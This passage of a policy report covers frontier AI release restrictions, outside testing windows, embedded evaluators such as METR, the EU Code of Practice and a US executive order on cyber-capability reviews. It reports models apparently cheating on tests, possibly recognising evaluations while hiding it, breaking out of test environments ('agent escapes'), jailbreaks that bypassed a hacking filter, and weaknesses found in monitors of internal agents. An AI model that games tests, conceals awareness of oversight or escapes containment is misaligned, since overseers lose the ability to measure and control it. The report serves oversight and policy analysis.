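The restriction also gave defenders unequal access. Large technology companies could search their software for flaws with Mythos Preview, while small firms and hospitals outside the programme had to use weaker tools or wait for their suppliers to fix the flaws. At the end of June, only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners in the US and abroad. Filters cause a milder form of the same problem, because security workers without special access get Opus 4.8 for the tasks where the stronger model would help most. The classifier that ended the suspension also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often.

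In return, defenders got a head start, though perhaps a short one. By June GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, had matched the first Mythos Preview checkpoint on The Last Ones. But on ExploitBench, which tests how well models build exploits for V8 flaws, it completed only 34% of the possible steps, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview. The head start therefore probably helped more against attackers who needed new exploits than against those breaking into badly protected networks.

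After a public release, a universal jailbreak could give any user something close to Mythos 5's hacking ability, a risk that a restricted release mostly avoids. Anthropic could repair the filter, but it could not take back exploits that attackers had already built. It can release a withheld model later, so caution is reasonable while the filters are new, as they were in April. However, withholding a model does little to prevent theft. Anthropic thought that a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

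The June suspension is harder to justify on the public evidence. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had not triggered a filter, yet every user lost the model. The eventual remedy was a narrower filter, much as OpenAI later restricted only Astra's hacking functions. The government might still reasonably have wanted a short pause while it found out how far the bypass went. The order also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which initially limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

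Anthropic and the government had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability, because weaker models could do the same work. A universal jailbreak that gave beginners the full abilities of Mythos 5 would score high on every measure except perhaps how easy it is to find.

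## How long outside testers had, from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6

In most cases disclosed since 2024, outside testers had between three working days and four weeks to test a model. The developer controls how long they have, because it decides when they receive the model and when the public does. For example, the AI Security Institute was still attacking Fable 5's filters when Anthropic released the model.

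The table below draws mainly on miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it but advises readers to consult the original documents. The list wrongly credits "Stein et al." with a footnote from *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) and may contain other mistakes, so its figures are provisional.

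Access time is how long a tester could use the model, while working time is how long the evaluation took. The fifth column shows how long before release the tester first had the model or began testing. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Model and release | Tester and subject | Access time | Working time | Start before release | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR, autonomy and AI research | 6 days | – | 9 days | – |
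| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR, autonomy | 7 days | – | – | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR, autonomy | – | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | – | – |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR, AI research and self-replication | Up to four weeks | Three weeks | 28 days | Pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK institute | Under a week | – | 7 days | Early snapshot |
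| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR, AI research and self-replication | – | Two weeks | 15 days | Pre-release checkpoint |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK institute | – | 8 days | 11 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US CAISI | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK institute | 3 working days | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US CAISI | One week | – | – | – |
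| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research, behaviour | – | – | 12 days | Two checkpoints |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, biology | – | 8 days | – | Two checkpoints |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | METR, AI research | 10 business days | – | – | – |

The last row comes from METR's summary of its evaluation. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, doesn't give the number of days METR had for testing. METR (2026) had the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk. This was better access than it had to GPT-4.5, when it tested an earlier checkpoint.

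The number of days is also a poor measure of effort. Ten people working for three days do as much work as one person working for six weeks. But they can't do everything in parallel, since someone has to build a new test, find out that it is broken and fix it before anyone can use the results.

The table can't show whether testing windows are getting shorter across the industry, because many developers use outside testers without disclosing how long they had, and the older figures often measure something else. OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, but the system card doesn't state how long each expert had the model. Outside red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o from about two and a half months before its release, but they tested snapshots from different stages of training, so that period isn't comparable with a week on a nearly finished model.

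### What METR could do with GPT-5

METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint on 10 July 2025, worked for three weeks and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. With o1-preview, it started nine days before release and finished three days before. OpenAI therefore had a little longer to act on METR's GPT-5 findings, though six days is still not much time to fix a serious problem.

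METR also concluded that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and runs outside human control. This conclusion saved work three months later, when METR spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged it to be a low-risk improvement of the kind it had anticipated. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

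The November judgement depended on both test scores and METR's conclusion that OpenAI had not changed the model's architecture, training incentives, tools or permissions in ways that would affect the risk. A tester can't learn most of this by questioning the model, so METR must have relied on information from OpenAI.

In 2025 OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, as Charnock and colleagues note. With an attestation, a company can warn testers that they have missed something without revealing trade secrets. But the testers get only a yes-or-no answer they can't check, and Charnock and colleagues place attestation at the lowest of their three levels of disclosure.

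### Why Apollo gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February. That left eight business days for testing, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time than that.

Apollo did some testing but decided not to give a formal assessment, because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Those experiments probably concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo had already raised the same concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rates of deception might have come from either good behaviour or recognition of the test.

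The problem is no easier with later models. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or may recognise them without writing it down. Testers would need further experiments to tell which.

Short testing windows therefore limit tests of propensity more than tests of capability. A model that breaks into a practice network has the skill to do so whether or not it knows the network is fake, but when a model behaves honestly in a simulation, testers still have to work out whether it did so because it recognised the test. Testers can run a standard set of hacking exercises in a week, but may need much longer to design a convincing test of a new model's behaviour.

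Anthropic released Opus 4.6 without Apollo's assessment. On 12 March, five weeks after the release, METR (2026) published a fuller outside review of one behavioural risk, assessing Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR read an unredacted version of that report, and Anthropic sent it a revised version on 3 March. METR had time to examine the argument and Anthropic had a chance to improve it, but customers were already using the model.

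### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues propose describing outside evaluations by how deeply testers can examine the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine the first two into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
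| AL2 | Also see the probabilities behind its answers and some internal activity, and train it further | Substantial, such as the developer's test methods and the accuracy of its filters | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | Examine and change its internal workings | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the results |

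The probabilities can replace a lot of repeated sampling. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts. Testers who see only its answers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that one at least once. If they can also see the answer's probability, they may need far fewer attempts to estimate the rate.

Better access can make up for some lost time, but time, access and information are not interchangeable. Testers who can only ask a model questions may find it almost impossible to discover a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, however much they know about the training data. Testers with only a few days can't make much use of hundreds of pages of internal reports.

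Charnock and colleagues think testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks. They rarely have time to design new tests, adapt their software to the model or repeat runs that failed. The European Union's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and the US government's voluntary reviews have a 30-day window. METR had exactly 20 business days to test GPT-5, if its access lasted until the day before release.

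A longer window also has a technical drawback. The developer may keep training the model while outsiders test it, so the version they first test could differ considerably from the released one. The developer could reduce this problem by later sending a nearly final checkpoint for a shorter round of repeat tests.

The main objection to deeper access is security. A tester who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may work out parts of its design, such as its size. A tester with full access to its internal workings might reconstruct some of its weights. Testers could also deliberately use a version without refusals to plan an attack, or carelessly leak a method for getting past the safeguards. Those who work with several developers may carry technical knowledge from one to another, even unintentionally.

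Attackers also target outside testers. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information either time.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can control most of these risks with methods other industries already use. Developers can keep the weights on their own servers, give testers temporary accounts, log their activity, and let them read sensitive documents only on site. These methods work well for AL1 and much of AL2. They are less adequate for AL3, where a mistake could expose far more and access controls can't erase what a tester remembers.

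Deeper access also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who have to set up accounts, answer questions and keep a test version running. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the evaluation and using standard terms so the two sides don't have to negotiate from scratch.

### Release deadlines

Short testing windows help developers meet their release dates, as Charnock and colleagues point out, while longer ones may delay a release. Anthropic described the arrangement for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice" with "very rapid turnaround". It received outside results within a week, but anything that took testers longer to find had to wait until after the launch.

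Frequent releases make longer testing windows harder to fit in. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out only three weeks apart, so testers who needed 20 business days with each before release would have had to start on the second model before the first was out.

A developer that gave every tester an extra month could lose much of its lead over its competitors. In an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described six weeks as a substantial delay because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

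This is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't establish that competition shortened any particular evaluation. A late start may mean that the model wasn't ready, and testers may need less time once they have built reusable tests. Even so, three working days with a leading model is enough only for a narrow set of prepared tests.

Developers present outside testing as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV. They have not argued publicly that it is unnecessary. Safety and speed are both easier to achieve if the testing doesn't have to fit into the last weeks before a launch.

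### Testing throughout development

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access like an employee's, and can follow a model from training to release. METR tried parts of this approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), spending a month assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. In a June progress report, METR (2026) called periodic assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to assess misalignment risk than testing a single model at its public release.

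METR has also tested safeguards that no single release would have prompted anyone to check. One of its employees spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported similar results from OpenAI, where a METR employee had worked with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

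METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute these in public without revealing what they cover.

The other two evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights afterwards.

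Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic described embedded evaluators in general as having access comparable to an employee's. But by mid-October, its partnership with Accenture was still at an early stage and more limited than its partnership with METR.

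### METR's November findings

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog post about the report, the work involved about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. Over eleven weeks, that staffing comes to roughly 28 person-weeks.

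Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that this assessment began before the new embedded programme and was separate from it, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It is still the best available example of what testers can find with deep access.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The main evidence was Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

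The result depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on less well-defined work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stressed that this figure was also uncertain. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

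Staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, reporting that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Unreleased models made an important difference. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, a figure that left out the newest of these models. An outsider who tested one model for ten days before its release couldn't have measured this trend, because the evidence was spread across several models and the company's internal records.

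METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

In September Anthropic reported that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. METR's central estimate is close enough to a doubling that whether Anthropic has reached the threshold depends on how one defines the pace and how much of the speedup one attributes to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, interpreted the policy and the evidence as meaning that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, in a post that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

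### How independent the evaluators are

Readers can't check much of the November assessment for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still freely share its main conclusions about risk and state where they depended on redacted material. The redactions included the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further, which thezvi complained about. METR had seen no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind several times during the work.

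McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify. He defended them by arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to make faster progress, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but it applies most strongly to the most important evidence, because the more an evaluator learns about what drives a company's progress, the less of it the company will want to publish.

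Publication rights differ between developers. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. Their informal understanding was that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions. OpenAI could still have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had since become more open in its negotiations.

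Both companies also choose their own reviewers. Anthropic believes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for this work and is funded by donations, with new commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But the companies give it access and free use of models, and a developer that disliked its findings could refuse to work with it again. Accenture is a commercial partner of Anthropic, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

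Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the six would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and have to leave some areas unexamined. His company sells security services, so he has an interest in larger audits, but his practical point is sound.

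So far METR's access has not stopped it from criticising Anthropic. In May METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. METR disagreed with Anthropic again in the November review, two weeks before the company's stock market debut.

On 30 November Amodei called for legislation that would require evaluators inside AI companies and testing by government agencies or by organisations those agencies license. Licensing would give developers less control over who reviews them, although they might still be able to choose among the licensed organisations.

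## The EU Code of Practice and the safety report for each model

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers to test their most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in detail how developers can meet their duties under the Act. A developer that follows the code analyses each risk separately, makes one decision about the whole model, and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

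### Which models pose systemic risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover only those with systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model belongs to this group if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

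Because capabilities are hard to measure, the law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would need about 6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold.

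This number is only a rough guide to danger, and it doesn't reflect the better training methods that Anthropic tried to capture with effective compute. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of parameters and the quality or size of its training data. In *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission says it is reviewing the threshold.

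According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers should notify the AI Office within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs well in advance, they can learn this before a run is finished.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

Article 55 of the Act contains the main safety duties for these models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, with a transition period for models already on the market. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns them into ten detailed commitments.

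| Subject | AI Act (binding) | Safety chapter of the code (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Standards for elicitation, staff, time and outside evaluators |
| Risk | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Acceptance criteria for each risk, a safety margin and a decision on whether to proceed |
| Incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
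| Security | Protect the model and its infrastructure | A stated security goal and a list of controls |

Following the code does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act. Under Article 55(2), a developer that follows neither the code nor a harmonised European standard must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined and xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Meta still has to comply with the Act, and releasing a model under an open licence does not remove the systemic-risk duties.

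### From separate risks to one decision

A signatory first writes a framework for managing risk and finalises it at least two weeks before release. The framework sets out tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier requires. In it, the signatory also estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far.

For each model, the developer then identifies the risks. Four are always included: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others, such as risks to critical infrastructure or public mental health. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework in 2025, but as a signatory it has committed to analysing harmful manipulation. The Code places automated AI research under loss of control, while OpenAI and Anthropic treat it as a separate danger.

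The developer analyses each risk separately. It writes scenarios for how the harm could happen, gathers evidence from sources such as past incidents and expert interviews, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must suit the risk and can measure what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. They must also include open-ended exploration to look for unexpected behaviour.

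The tiers are the code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers for each of the four listed risks must be measurable and based on capabilities, though the developer may also consider propensities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer also needs a safety margin, in case testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, the model improves later or a safeguard fails. If the case for release relies on a safeguard, testers must try to defeat it, for example with jailbreaks or further training.

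The decision covers the whole model. Each individual risk and the overall risk must be acceptable. Otherwise, the developer must reduce the risk before it continues with development, release or use. It may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model, and it must repeat the assessment after adding safeguards.

Samwald and colleagues don't give a formula for combining the separate risks into an overall one, and leave each developer to describe and justify its own method. A careful developer could use this step to consider how the risks combine, but a less careful one could declare the overall risk acceptable because each separate risk is.

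The code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. A company can comply, for example, by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in October 2026, contains a detailed checklist for assigning these roles.

The developer sets out its whole case in a Model Report. The report contains the developer's reasons for going ahead, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, the relevant test results and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also contains at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the AI Office can see what the model did. The public may get only a summary of the report.

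In the code, a "model" generally means all the versions that contribute to its risk, including the most advanced, those with the fewest safeguards and those in wide use. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so they would probably count as one model and share one report. That report would have to explain how their safeguards and risks differ. A developer can also cover several models in one report if readers couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

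### How the code limits repeated work

Developers must complete the full process before release and again whenever an update to the Model Report is due. In between, they run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points they choose, such as dates, stages of training or amounts of compute. A worrying result can lead to a deeper assessment, but developers don't have to repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still hold.

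The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models can save the most work. A developer compares a new model with a reference model, one risk at a time. The reference model must have completed the full process or have been on the market before the code was published, and the developer must know it well. The new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
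- The model scores no higher on up-to-date benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

The developer can then go without outside evaluators for that risk, but it still has to file a Model Report and explain the comparison. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

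This rule suits a model like GPT-6 Luna, which scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High biological capability. It is less useful for a flagship, which a developer usually releases because it is more capable than the last one.

The rule could also allow gradual drift, because the chapter doesn't clearly prevent a model that qualified by comparison from becoming the reference for the next one. If the developer disregards a minor gain in each model, the gains could add up, much as they could under the latest version of Anthropic's policy. The third condition offers some protection, but the developer applies it.

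After release, developers must update the Model Report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety has become materially weaker. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, a serious incident or near miss with a similar model, and better test methods. This rule might have required an update after Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Fable 5, but Anthropic's own policy did not require a new assessment so soon.

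Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model has not changed, if they will release a more capable one in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk.

Smaller companies have to assess the same risks as larger ones, but they can put less detail in their Model Reports, give oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation. Companies that fine-tune someone else's model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

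If a model isn't similarly safe, its developer can omit outside evaluators only if it fails to find qualified ones. Cost and a tight release schedule are not valid reasons. The developer must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when judging the risk.

### A minor update and a major one

Suppose a developer releases a model in March after completing the full process. In May, the developer improves the model's writing style. In September, the developer trains it further on programming and lets it use software tools unattended for much longer.

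| | March release | May update | September update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking benchmark | 48% | 47% | 71% |
| Biology benchmark | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Unattended work | 2 hours | 2 hours | 30 hours |

Lighter tests of the May update show no gain in dangerous ability, and the tools and safeguards are the same. The original case for release still holds, so the developer does not need to repeat the full process or update the Model Report. If the developer released the update as a separate model, it would need a new Model Report, but it could probably use the March model as the reference for every risk and would not need outside evaluators.

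The September update no longer qualifies as similarly safe for hacking, because of the benchmark score, or for loss of control, because the model can work alone for 30 hours. The developer must finish the full process and update the Model Report before release, and needs outside evaluators for both risks.

Biology is harder to judge because, although the benchmark score has not changed, a model that can work for 30 hours might help with long research projects that the benchmark doesn't measure. If the developer can reasonably foresee a material increase in risk, it must bring in outside evaluators for biology too. Three evaluations of 20 business days each would take four weeks in parallel, or twelve weeks if one team did them in turn.

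### What the code says about 20 business days

The 20-day testing period comes from an appendix on the resources evaluation teams need. Developers must give their own teams and outside evaluators enough time to design or adapt tests, fix errors, run the tests and analyse the results. As an example of enough time, Samwald and colleagues state that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

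The figure of 20 business days is guidance, so a shorter test doesn't automatically breach the code, and a new or difficult method may need more time. But the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so a developer that allowed three days for an untried test would have trouble justifying it. Most of the outside testing windows that developers have disclosed were shorter than 20 business days.

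The 20 days also don't have to delay release, because teams can test different risks at the same time and start while the model is still in training, as long as the results still apply to the final version. The Commission may give more precise advice. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, mentioned guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes.

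### Release without approval

Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model. A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but it does not have to wait for a reply.

The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer immediately provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The AI Office might then not see the full test results until three weeks after the public gets the model.

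*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can still evaluate models before release and restrict access to them. Most releases can therefore go ahead without waiting for official clearance, but the Commission has to notice a dangerous model in time to stop it.

The AI Act exempts some models used only for internal processes, but not those with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

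### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

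The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A request does not mean the Commission has found a breach.

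In November, Virkkunen told journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators; the code contains the detailed requirement to use them. If the Commission enforces her interpretation, even developers that haven't signed the code will need outside testers.

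Enforcement now focuses mainly on the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

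Virkkunen said the Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Under the code, a developer must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

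Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The sources said that in October the Commission had asked questions about the incidents. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

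Formal proceedings would test how far the Act applies to models before release. The Act has exemptions for research, but Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The proceedings could also increase tension with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

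### Claims of burden and delay

Industry objected to the burden while the code was still a draft. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that reporting on assessments every six months would divert safety engineers and researchers to redundant documentation. It also argued that the time, computing budgets and access expected for outside evaluators went far beyond existing practice.

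The final code partly meets the first objection. Developers normally assess their frameworks once a year, and the requirement to update Model Reports every six months has several exceptions. The second objection still applies, because developers must give outside evaluators adequate access, time and computing power, which costs money. But these requirements also address the short testing periods and limited access that have weakened earlier evaluations.

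The safety report is unlikely to delay a release, since developers can file the full version afterwards. A 20-day outside evaluation is more likely to cause a delay, but only if the developer can't give testers a suitable version of the model early enough.

Europeans had to wait for several frontier models in 2026, but the known reasons had little to do with EU law. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, US export controls interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at first because the US administration asked it to.

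Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* links Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos to the code, which lists staged access as a possible safeguard. The restrictions fit the code, but that doesn't mean the code caused them, and they also applied outside Europe.

A model that launched elsewhere and reached Europe later would be better evidence of an EU effect. Even then, the delay might be due to data protection law, competition law or a commercial decision rather than the AI Act. A developer that opposes the rules also has a reason to blame them. Such claims are harder to check because the Commission has declined to comment on which versions of the companies' models are available in the EU, etailment reports.

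## Executive Order 14409 and government tests of hacking ability

The US government's scheme for reviewing unreleased models starts from a single capability, hacking. President Trump created the scheme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, two months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. Developers take part voluntarily, and the tests are classified.

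### What Section 3 sets up

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to create a test and a framework for using it. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) led the work.

The agencies had to develop a classified way of measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency that also protects secret government networks, decides which models qualify. He must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House.

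Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

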